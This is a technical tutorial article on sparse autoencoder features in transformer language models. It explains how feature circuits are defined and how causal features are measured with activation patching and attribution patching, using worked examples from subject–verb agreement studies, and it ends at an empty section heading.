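# Sparse Autoencoder Features as Units of Circuits: How Causal Features Are Defined and Measured with Attribution Patching

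## What are sparse autoencoder features, circuits and patching?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. Before a language model predicts the next word, it turns its text into long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a large set it has learned. These directions are called features, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as plural nouns or words about nursing, which makes them attractive as parts of an explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, need to know which features affect the output, as well as which are active. The usual procedure estimates how much the output would change if a given feature took another value. It does this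 for every feature at once and counts a feature as causal if its estimate passes a threshold.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector called the residual stream for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers read what earlier layers have written to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

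A layer writes to the stream twice. Its attention heads read the residual stream at other tokens and copy information across, which is the only way anything about a noun can reach a verb position further along. Its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out normalisation, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, one layer comes to

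h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the residual stream on the way in and h″ is the residual stream on the way out. (Some models, including the Pythia model that appears below, compute both additions from the same h, so a layer's attention output cannot affect the MLP of the same layer.) After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores, the logits, into probabilities. There are thus three natural places to look for the parts of an explanation: the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream.

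### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as the units of a circuit, though they are the obvious choice. "Neuron" here means one of the numbers that come out of the MLP's nonlinear function, as in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron matters for a prediction does little to explain why. There is even less reason to expect each coordinate of the residual stream to have its own meaning. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the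 model would behave exactly as before.

The usual explanation for these mixed, or polysemantic, neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space. A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can contain many more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap between these directions causes little interference as long as few of the properties are present at once.

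Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Bricken and colleagues argue that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Their example is a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts that kind correctly and has to guess among three tokens for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that fires for two. Whichever account is right for a given model, neurons make poor units, and a natural next step is to look for a set of directions that need not line up with them.

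### The decomposition

Let x be the activation vector at one place in the model and one token. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write what a sparse autoencoder does to it as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a unit vector in the same space as x and is the direction of feature i. The number fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, which is zero for almost every feature on any given token. The bias b is the same for every input. The SAE error ε(x) is the part of x that the other terms don't reconstruct. The full set of features is the dictionary, and the number of features is its width.

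An encoder computes the activations. It subtracts the bias from x, multiplies by a matrix and adds a second bias to get one raw number per feature. A rule then keeps some of these numbers and sets the rest to zero. A decoder multiplies each remaining activation by its direction and adds up the results, so the columns of the decoder's matrix are the vᵢ. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring the reconstruction close to x. The original recipe also adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty), which favors reconstructions from few features. The vᵢ have fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the directions to match, without making anything sparser.

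This objective doesn't depend on what the rest of the model does with x. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because a feature's downstream effects can then serve as an independent check on it. It also means that a dictionary may well contain directions that help reconstruct x but have no effect on the behaviour being studied.

Three rules for deciding which features are active are in common use.

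- **ReLU** sets negative raw numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The L1 penalty has to supply the sparsity, and as a side effect it pushes down the activations of features that really are present.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest raw numbers at each token and sets the others to zero. The number of active features is then a setting that the researcher picks in advance.
- **JumpReLU** gives each feature its own learned threshold, keeps a raw number unchanged if it exceeds the threshold, and otherwise sets it to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced these autoencoders, motivates the rule with features whose raw number is low but still sometimes positive when the feature is absent, a case in which ReLU would let the noise through.

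Suppose four features have raw numbers 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 and −1.0. ReLU leaves three active, TopK with k = 1 leaves one, and JumpReLU with all thresholds at 0.3 leaves two. The average number of active features per token is called L0.

Since the error is by definition whatever remains, the equation holds exactly, and one can put its right-hand side in place of x without changing the model's output at all. Features and error then become parts of the model's own computation that an experimenter can alter one at a time. Moving feature i from activation f to f′ changes x to

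x′ = x + (f′ − f) vᵢ

and leaves the error where it was. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, explain why it should stay. If the experimenter swaps in the bare reconstruction, the measured effect mixes the change to the feature with the damage from dropping ε(x). The damage need not be small: Marks and colleagues put the error of their own dictionaries at 1–15% of the variance in x.

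The literature uses the word "feature" in two ways. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that stands for a concept and is causally relevant to it, so a feature is causal by definition. Measuring whether features are causal requires a broader definition, in which a feature is any learned direction in the dictionary, whether or not it has causal effects. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which accompanies a large public release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, calls these learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts they may or may not match.

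### Circuits

Any run of a model is a graph of computations, whose nodes are intermediate results and whose edges show which results feed into which. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. It studied how a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the nodes of its circuit were attention heads. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a circuit is the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task, meaning that the behaviour survives when everything outside the subgraph is disabled. A subgraph can meet the first definition but not the second if it contributes to the behaviour but is too small to reproduce it, or if it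 reproduces the behaviour but includes many unnecessary parts.

The choice of nodes is separate from either definition. With attention heads as nodes, a circuit has a few dozen parts, and researchers have to work out what each head does. With features as nodes, each part has a narrower role and may be interpretable from the start, but there are vastly more candidates. Marks and colleagues use one node for each feature at each token position and also include the SAE errors as nodes, so that their graph still accounts for the whole computation.

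### Activation patching on one example

Activation patching is the direct method for finding out whether a node matters. In the version discussed here, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, researchers overwrite some activations during a run with stored activations from a run on a different input, then observe what happens to the output. The technique is also called causal tracing and interchange intervention, among other names (Zhang and Nanda, 2023, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*).

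Marks and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers". A model that has learned English grammar should prefer "is" after the first and "are" after the second. To turn that preference into a single number, the metric, they take

m = log P(are) − log P(is)

which is negative when the model favours the singular and positive when it favours the plural. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, so m is also just the difference between the two logits. A graded number of this kind is more useful than a count of right and wrong answers, because a single feature may shift the balance between the verbs without tipping it over.

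For one feature at the position of the noun, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the model on "The teachers" and store the feature's activation.
2. Run it on "The teacher" and record m.
3. Run it on "The teacher" again, set the feature to the stored activation when the computation reaches it, let everything after that point recompute, and record m again.

The exact effect of the feature for this pair of prompts is the second value of m minus the first. For example, suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.02 and "is" a probability of 0.20 in step 2, so m is −2.30. If the patch changes these probabilities to 0.03 and 0.15, m becomes −1.61 and the exact effect is +0.69. The model still gives "is" a higher probability than "are", but the patch has moved it towards the plural.

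The two prompts are nearly identical so that the experiment picks out the features that carry the difference in number. A feature that responds equally to "teacher" and "teachers", perhaps one for professions, has the same activation in both runs, so patching it has zero effect, even if the model could not do the task without that feature. A different contrasting prompt would pick out different features. Where no contrasting prompt is available, Marks and colleagues set the feature to zero instead.

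### The agreement study

Marks and colleagues presented *Sparse Feature Circuits* at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025, and it remains a convenient case to think with, because the task is small enough to follow by hand. The model is Pythia-70M, a six-layer transformer with 70 million parameters, tiny by present standards. They trained one dictionary on the embeddings and one on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream, which makes 19. All of them follow the ReLU recipe with the L1 penalty, and each saw about two billion tokens of general text. (The Marks and colleagues slides from the conference add a larger model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, and the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries.)

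The task has four forms, and Marks and colleagues adapted its data from earlier work on syntactic agreement. The prompts in each pair differ only in whether the noun that governs the verb is singular or plural.

| Form | Original prompt | Contrasting prompt | Verb forms in the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | is, are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | likes, like |
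| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | do, does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | has, have |

The last two forms are harder because another noun stands between the subject and its verb. In the relative-clause example, that noun has the opposite number from the subject, so a model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would get the verb wrong.

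### Why exact patching costs too much

Each dictionary has 64 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions. Pythia-70M's vectors have 512 dimensions, which gives 32,768 features per dictionary and about 620,000 across all 19 dictionaries. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every node it tests, and each token position has its own copy of every feature.

A feature that is inactive on both prompts has zero effect, so it doesn't need to be tested. The L0 values that Marks and colleagues report for their dictionaries add up to roughly 1,900 active features per token. In "The athlete that the managers like", the prompts first diverge at the second word, which leaves five positions to test, counting one token per word. Testing them takes at least 9,000 runs for a single pair of prompts, and perhaps twice as many, because the contrasting prompt activates features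 of its own. This is feasible for one pair on a model this small, but a hundred pairs would take around a million runs or more. In a larger model, each run takes more compute and there are usually more features to test. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects together, and the number of passes it makes through the model does not grow with the number of features.

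## What does it mean to call a feature causal?

Roughly, a feature is causal if changing its activation changes the output enough to matter. This definition doesn't specify what value to change the activation to, which output to measure, which prompts to use, or how large an effect is enough. Researchers make these choices differently, so two studies can disagree about whether the same feature is causal without either being wrong.

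### The indirect effect

The exact effect in the "teacher" example has a standard formula, which Marks and colleagues write as

IE = m(x | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x)

x is the prompt (no longer the activation vector), a is the feature's activation at one token, and a_patch is the replacement value. The do(...) notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and marks a value that the experimenter sets directly. A change of prompt affects the output by many routes, and IE (indirect effect) measures the effect through a.

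The choice of a_patch changes the experiment but not the formula. For example, a feature with direction v might have an activation of 4 on the prompt under study, 1 on the contrasting prompt, and 3 on average over the task's prompts.

| Intervention | Added to the activation vector | What a nonzero effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the contrasting prompt | −3v | How the feature differs between the two prompts |
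| Mean | −1v | How this prompt departs from a typical one |
| Zero | −4v | The feature being active at all |
| Steering with strength 2 | +2v | The direction v, whether or not the feature is active |

Steering adds a fixed multiple of the feature's decoder direction, regardless of the feature's current activation. At a token where the feature is inactive, zero ablation changes nothing, while steering moves the activation vector as far as it does at any other token.

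*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter, though it studies neurons rather than features. A small model answered two-option questions about capital cities, and the metric was the logit of the correct letter minus that of the wrong one. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut this margin by 27%. Setting them to their mean, or to their values on other capital questions, left it almost unchanged. These replacements barely altered the neurons' values, which varied little between questions (typical magnitude 2.5, typical deviation 0.12). The model relied on these neurons' activity, but there was no sign that the activity carried information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

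Zero is a more natural replacement value for sparse autoencoder features, since most are at zero on any given token. For this reason, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) exempts them from the usual objection to zero ablation. But a feature that fires at about the same strength on every prompt of a task would behave like Yavuz's neurons.

### Causal relative to what?

A feature i is causal relative to a model M, a metric m, a set of prompts D, a replacement value r and a threshold T. Changing any of these can change whether the same feature counts as causal. For example, a feature that raises the probability of "are" relative to "is" may not affect the probability of a full stop. The label also depends on how effects are combined, because each prompt and token position gives its own effect. When the prompts share a template, Marks and colleagues average the effects across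 prompts at each position. Otherwise, they first sum a feature's effects over the positions in each prompt, then average across prompts.

"Feature 1,204 is causal" is an incomplete statement because it doesn't specify the effect or the intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to state both the quantity they are estimating and the class of interventions it refers to. In their example, overwriting some activations changes how often a model refuses requests. This supports the claim that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks.

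### Three working definitions

Marks and colleagues include a feature in the circuit if its average indirect effect on one task is large in absolute value. This definition is useful for finding which features carry a particular distinction, such as singular versus plural.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, look for features that matter for a model's output in general, so they use 200 passages of general text with no contrasting prompts. Their metric is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the whole next-token distribution changes. A feature's score is the average absolute value of its activation times the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes. The score is a first-order estimate of how much setting the feature to zero would change the metric. The features in the top 2% at a reference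 width count as causal.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, start from an intervention that someone plans to carry out. If Δ is the change it makes to the activations and F is the output of interest, their quantity is

α(Δ) = E[Δ · ∇F]

that is, the average first-order effect of that change, with its sign. It has no built-in threshold. It is the number to look at before steering with a feature or removing it, when the direction of the change matters as much as its size.

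The sign can be informative. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing one feature raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403, so the feature had been working against the correct answer. (They picked this example afterwards, as an illustration. In the same example, removing the feature that looked most important from activation data alone changed almost nothing.)

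The three definitions can give the same feature different scores even when its effects are measured correctly. Suppose its effect is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. Marks and colleagues average the effects before taking the absolute value, which gives 0, while Sarkar and Deka take absolute values before averaging, which gives 1. Guo and colleagues use the signed average, which is also 0 here but can differ between interventions on the same feature. For example, suppose the feature has activation 2 on half of the prompts, where the gradient along its direction is +1, and is inactive on the rest, where the gradient is −1. Steering makes the same change on every prompt, so its average first-order effect is proportional to the average gradient, which is 0. Zero ablation changes only the prompts on which the feature is active, so its average effect is −(2 × 1 + 0)/2 = −1.

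Sarkar and Deka also tested how far their labels overlap with those of Marks and colleagues, using 56 subject–verb agreement features from one layer of Pythia-70M. When they computed their score on the agreement prompts, 55 of the 56 were in the top 5%. On general text, they recovered only about two (4%), so most of the features that matter for agreement are not among those that matter most for general text. The top 5% of that dictionary holds 1,639 features, nearly 1,600 of which were not among the 56, which makes the overlap on the agreement prompts somewhat less impressive.

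### When two causes hide each other

All three definitions score one feature at a time. Mueller traces this practice to the counterfactual theory of causation associated with the philosopher David Lewis. On this theory, an event E depends on an event C if E happens when C does and would not have happened without C. A standard problem for this theory is overdetermination. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The breaking then depends on neither rock, because the bottle would still have broken if either one had been missing.

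The same thing happens with two features whose combined contribution saturates:

m = min(1, f₁ + f₂), with f₁ = f₂ = 1

Suppose the metric is m = min(1, f₁ + f₂) and both features equal 1, so m = 1. Setting f₁ to zero gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, an effect of 0, and setting only f₂ to zero gives the same result. Setting both to zero reduces m to 0. Neither feature would count as causal at any threshold above zero, even though together they account for the entire metric.

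Better estimates of the single effects don't help, because the exact effects are zero. The gradient is also zero, since a small change in either feature leaves the sum above 1. A first-order estimate for removing both features is the sum of the two single estimates, so it is zero too and misses the interaction between the features. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the drop in the metric from a joint ablation equals the sum of the single drops plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. In this example, the single drops are both 0 and the interaction term is 1, which gives the joint drop of 1.

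Real networks are continuous, so redundant features should usually show at least a small effect. Mueller argues that researchers then apply a threshold, which turns these graded effects back into a yes or a no. For example, if f₁ = f₂ = 0.6, removing either feature lowers m from 1 to 0.6. This effect of 0.4 falls below a threshold of 0.5, so neither feature is labeled causal.

It is less clear how often this happens in language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect often add up, so each can still be detected. The cases documented by then were of preemption, where one cause stops another from acting, as if Suzy's rock had arrived first. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for completing a sentence with the right name, some "backup" attention heads take over when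 researchers disable the main ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this again in GPT-2 small. Disabling the main heads raised one backup head's effect from 0.05 to 0.31 but changed the effects of three others by at most 0.02, so not every head labeled "backup" takes over.

Backup components also make the main component look weaker. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a component that contributes 0.2 would show an effect of 0.06, which could easily fall below a threshold.

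The evidence on sparse autoencoder features is more limited. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) removed features that respond to a single token, testing eight combinations of model and dictionary. The token's logit fell in all eight. But in one family of dictionaries, the token tended to keep its rank among the candidates, which the paper classifies as local redundancy.

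In the min example, removing both features has a larger effect than the two single effects added together. Some results called redundancy show the opposite. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a model of biological cells, cites an experiment on 20 pairs of features in which removing both had a smaller effect than that sum. A search that removes one feature at a time misses causes only when they follow the pattern in the min example.

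### Causes of causes

Counterfactual dependence is also not transitive. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he did not survive because of the boulder. Let f₁ represent the boulder, f₂ the ducking and m the survival, where f₂ copies f₁ and m = 1 − f₁(1 − f₂). When f₁ = 1, both f₂ and m are 1. Setting f₂ to 0 while keeping f₁ at 1 changes m to 0. Setting f₁ to 0 also changes f₂ to 0, but m stays at 1.

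A feature early in a model can therefore have a near-zero effect on the output but a large effect on something that matters for the output. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues had traced how the model continues a numbered list, and their circuit contained a layer-3 feature for succession with nothing leading into it. Mueller kept the method and changed only the metric, from the output to the activation of the succession feature. This revealed a chain from detectors of particular numbers, through features for number sequences, to features for increasing sequences.

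Keeping every local cause of this kind would make circuits too large to read. The new graph already included a feature for numbers inside a certain citation format, which probably reflects the texts used more than how the model counts. Mueller advises keeping some local causes and using varied prompts, so that features specific to a narrow type of text are less likely to pass the threshold.

### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

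A feature can be causal in at least three senses. It is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when the feature is replaced and the rest of the input is unchanged. It is sufficient if inserting its value into a run that lacks the behaviour produces the behaviour. It contributes if changing it affects the metric, even if the behaviour neither appears nor disappears.

Heimersheim and Nanda match each of the first two to a direction of patching. In noising, the experimenter runs the prompt that shows the behaviour and inserts values from the contrasting prompt to see which ones break the behaviour. In denoising, the experimenter runs the contrasting prompt and inserts values from the prompt that shows the behaviour to see which ones restore it. Three toy metrics show how the results of the two methods differ.

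| Metric | Effect of removing one feature from f₁ = f₂ = 1 | Effect of inserting one feature into f₁ = f₂ = 0 | Each feature is |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, f₁ + f₂) | 0 | +1 | Sufficient but not necessary |
| min(f₁, f₂) | −1 | 0 | Necessary but not sufficient |
| (f₁ + f₂)/2 | −½ | +½ | Contributing |

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this for the class of interventions it studies, showing that neither kind of effect bounds the other without further assumptions.

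How much the direction matters depends on the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both methods. On the agreement data of Marks and colleagues, where one word changes between singular and plural, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.996). On the name-completion task, with contrasting prompts that replace all the names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The direction therefore matters little in the agreement study, but we shouldn't expect labels from other tasks to be as insensitive to it.

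If a feature is labeled causal because its indirect effect passes a threshold, the label is evidence that the feature contributes to the output. The feature in the "teacher" example contributed to the plural but was not sufficient for it, since the model still preferred "is" after the patch. Few studies of features test for more than contribution. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tests for necessity and sufficiency by removing features from inputs that express a relation and inserting them into neutral ones. However, its metric comes from a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the relation from the activations, so its results are about which features are necessary and sufficient for the probe to detect the relation.

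Sufficiency also has a weakness, because a patch can cause a new answer while revealing little about how the model produced the original one. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a constructed case in which a patch changes the answer by sending a signal through a pathway that was inactive in the original run.

### Finding hidden causes

The easiest remedy for overdetermination is to test both directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend and Mueller endorses. In the min example, inserting either feature into a run where both are zero has an effect of +1, so this test detects both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point with an output that is on when A or B is on, where A and B both copy the input. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces every output. Distinguishing either from the full circuit requires switching on a single component while the input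 is off.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this to classify the connections between components. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND, as in the second row of the table. One that only denoising finds belongs to an OR, as in the first row, and one that both find is additive. The two searches must use matching thresholds, because otherwise an additive connection can pass only one of them and look like an AND or an OR. Chen and colleagues also find that gradient-based estimates with noising miss every input to an OR, whereas a search that removes components one after another keeps some of them. It can do so because, as in the min example, removing f₂ has an effect of −1 once f₁ has been permanently removed.

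The same idea works for finding backup components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) disables a given component and looks for others whose ablation effect then grows. This requires knowing which component to disable first. In preemption, the active cause is visible and can be disabled first, but Mueller notes that there is no such clue in cases of overdetermination.

That leaves joint interventions. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons on questions that take two steps, such as one whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba". Patching in values from the simpler question about the intermediate step usually switched the answer to "Simba" or its equivalent. Where the full group did so, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it alone in 3 of 10 cases in one model and in 7 of 8 in another. (This need not be overdetermination of the min kind. Purely additive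 effects can produce it too, as long as each subset adds up to enough.)

Testing every subset of features doesn't scale, because each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Even testing every pair takes a lot of compute, since the roughly 1,900 features active at one token of Pythia-70M form about 1.8 million pairs. The Shapley value is a compromise. It averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be removed one at a time, and researchers usually estimate it from a sample of those orders. In the min example, removing the first feature has an effect of 0 and removing the second has an effect of −1, regardless of which feature is first, so each feature's Shapley value is −½. This credits both features, although no single removal in the example has an effect of −½.

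## How is a feature's attribution patching score computed?

A feature's attribution patching score is the rate at which the metric changes with the feature's activation, multiplied by the change the intervention would make to that activation. If the metric rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation and the intervention lowers the activation by 2, the score is 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6. The method is fast because a single backward pass gives the rates for all the features at once.

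### The first-order approximation

Fix a prompt and a token, and treat m as a function of one feature's activation f, with everything later in the model recomputing as f changes. If r is the replacement value, the exact effect is m(r) − m(f). A Taylor expansion around the original value gives

m(r) − m(f) = (r − f) · ∂m/∂f + ½ (r − f)² · ∂²m/∂f² + …

where the derivatives are those at f. Attribution patching (AtP) keeps the first term and drops the rest:

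AtP = (r − f) · ∂m/∂f

In other words, it follows the tangent line at the original value instead of the curve itself. The score is exact if m is a straight-line function of the activation between f and r. If m curves smoothly, the error shrinks roughly with the square of the change, so small changes are safer than large ones. (Keeping the next term as well gives a second-order correction.)

The dictionary makes the slope easy to find. Since x = Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ + b + ε, raising fᵢ by one unit with the error held fixed moves x by exactly vᵢ. By the chain rule,

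∂m/∂fᵢ = ∇ₓm · vᵢ

Each entry of the activation gradient ∇ₓm is the rate at which m changes along one dimension of x. The gradient's dot product with vᵢ is the feature's slope, the rate at which m changes as x moves in the feature's direction. In Pythia-70M, the 512 numbers in one activation gradient therefore determine the slopes of all 32,768 features in a dictionary.

When the replacement value is zero, the formula becomes

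AtP = −fᵢ (∇ₓm · vᵢ)

so an inactive feature always scores zero. It still has a slope, because the slope depends on the feature's direction and not on whether the feature is active. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, suggest using such gradients to look for features that would have a large effect if someone switched them on.

The minus sign gives a negative score to a feature that supports the metric, since removing the feature lowers m. This convention varies. For example, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) subtracts the contrasting value from the original one, which reverses every sign.

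The SAE error gets a score in the same way, ∇ₓm · (ε′ − ε), where ε′ is the error on the contrasting prompt. The bias is the same on both prompts, so the scores of all the features and the error at one place and token add up to

∇ₓm · (x′ − x)

which is the score for replacing the whole activation vector. As Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, points out, scores add up like this within a layer but not across layers. A later layer's activation is partly a result of an earlier one's, so adding their scores would count some of the same effect twice.

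That post introduced attribution patching under its present name, and Nanda gives much of the credit to colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The post's main version runs in the denoising direction, so the gradient comes from the run on the contrasting prompt. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses the noising direction, with the gradient from the original prompt, and applies the method to connections between components. Marks and colleagues also use the noising direction, but for features. Kramár and colleagues trace the underlying idea to work from 2016 and 2017 on pruning, which shrinks a network by removing parts that hardly affect its output.

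### An example with two features

Suppose the activation vector has two dimensions, the bias and error are zero, and there are two features:

v₁ = (1, 0), with activation f₁ = 2

v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with activation f₂ = 1

Then x = 2v₁ + v₂ = (2.6, 0.8). Let the metric be the product of the two coordinates, m = x₁x₂, which is 2.08 here. The activation gradient is (x₂, x₁) = (0.8, 2.6), so the slopes are

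∂m/∂f₁ = (0.8, 2.6) · (1, 0) = 0.8

∂m/∂f₂ = (0.8, 2.6) · (0.6, 0.8) = 2.56

Setting f₁ to zero gives a score of −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. Removing the feature and recomputing changes x to (0.6, 0.8) and lowers m by 1.6, to 0.48, so the estimate is exact.

The score for f₂ is −1 × 2.56 = −2.56. Removing the feature leaves x = (2, 0) and m = 0, so the exact effect is −2.08 and the estimate is too large in magnitude by 0.48.

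Writing the metric in terms of the activations explains the difference:

m = 0.8 f₁f₂ + 0.48 f₂²

With f₂ held fixed, m is a straight line in f₁, so the linear approximation is exact. In f₂, m is a parabola that flattens as f₂ falls towards zero, so the slope at f₂ = 1 is steeper than the average slope between 1 and 0. Lowering f₂ only to 0.9 gives a score of −0.256 against an exact effect of −0.2512. The error is one hundredth of the error from lowering f₂ to zero, though the change in f₂ is one tenth as large.

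The example also shows why scores within a layer should be added with care. Because the approximation is linear, the sum of the two scores, −4.16, is the first-order estimate for removing both features, even if the model itself is not linear. But removing both only reduces m from 2.08 to zero. Part of the excess comes from the curvature in f₂. The rest comes from the term 0.8 f₁f₂, which disappears when either feature is removed, so each feature's score includes all of it. For the same reason, even the exact effects of removing each feature alone sum to −3.68.

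### Putting the features into the model

Software such as PyTorch computes gradients by backpropagation. It records the operations that produce m, then applies the chain rule backwards through them to get the derivative of m with respect to every recorded quantity. These derivatives account for every path from a feature to the output, including paths through attention to later tokens. Because m is a single number, one backward pass computes all of them.

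A model's ordinary computation contains x but not the feature activations, so Marks and colleagues replace x with its decomposition during the forward pass. This leaves the output unchanged but makes the features part of the recorded computation.

Done naively, this gives every feature a gradient of zero. Call the incoming vector x_in, the outgoing vector x_out and the reconstruction x̂. The natural way to compute the error is to subtract the reconstruction from the input, which makes the outgoing vector

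x_out = x̂ + (x_in − x̂)

Raising fᵢ by one unit adds vᵢ to the first x̂ and subtracts it again through the second, so

∂x_out/∂fᵢ = vᵢ − vᵢ = 0

The software treats the error as something that adjusts to compensate for any change in a feature. In the intervention, by contrast, the error stays where it was. The remedy is a stop gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant during the backward pass:

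x_out = x̂ + stopgrad(x_in − x̂)

Now ∂x_out/∂fᵢ = vᵢ, as it should be.

The stop gradient on the error distorts the gradients for features in earlier layers. With the error held constant, x_out depends on x_in only through the encoder and decoder, so the gradient omits whatever part of a change the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. But x_out equals x_in for every input, so the gradient should pass through unchanged. Marks and colleagues ensure this with a pass-through gradient, which replaces the gradient at x_in with the gradient at x_out. Their Pythia-70M setup has dictionaries at every layer, so without this step each dictionary would further distort the gradient as it is propagated back to the embeddings.

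Elimadi uses a more compact version,

x_out = x_in + x̂ − stopgrad(x̂)

In the forward pass, the two copies of x̂ cancel, so the model's output is unchanged. In the backward pass, gradients flow only through the first copy, and each feature gets the gradient vᵢ · ∇ₓm. As written, the formula gives earlier layers the correct gradient plus an unwanted term that passes through the encoder. This doesn't matter in Elimadi's experiment, which scores the features of a single dictionary, but it would matter if there were another dictionary earlier in the model.

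One can also avoid the insertion by running the unmodified model, saving ∇ₓm and multiplying it by the decoder directions. This gives the same result for attribution patching. Marks and colleagues mention this option but do not use it.

With the insertion, the procedure for a pair of prompts is as follows.

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store the feature activations and errors at every token.
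2. Run it on the original prompt, with the decomposition in place, and compute m.
3. Run backpropagation from m to get the slope for each feature at each token.
4. Multiply each slope by the feature's stored activation minus its original activation.

Computing the scores takes two forward passes and one backward pass. If the replacement value is zero, the contrasting run isn't needed, so one forward pass and one backward pass are enough. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so a pair of prompts takes the equivalent of about four forward passes. Exact patching of "The athlete that the managers like" would take at least 9,000 forward passes.

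The speedup grows with the length of the prompt and the number of parts. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda calculates that attribution patching would score every attention head at every position about 30,000 times faster than patching each one. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

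### Integrated gradients

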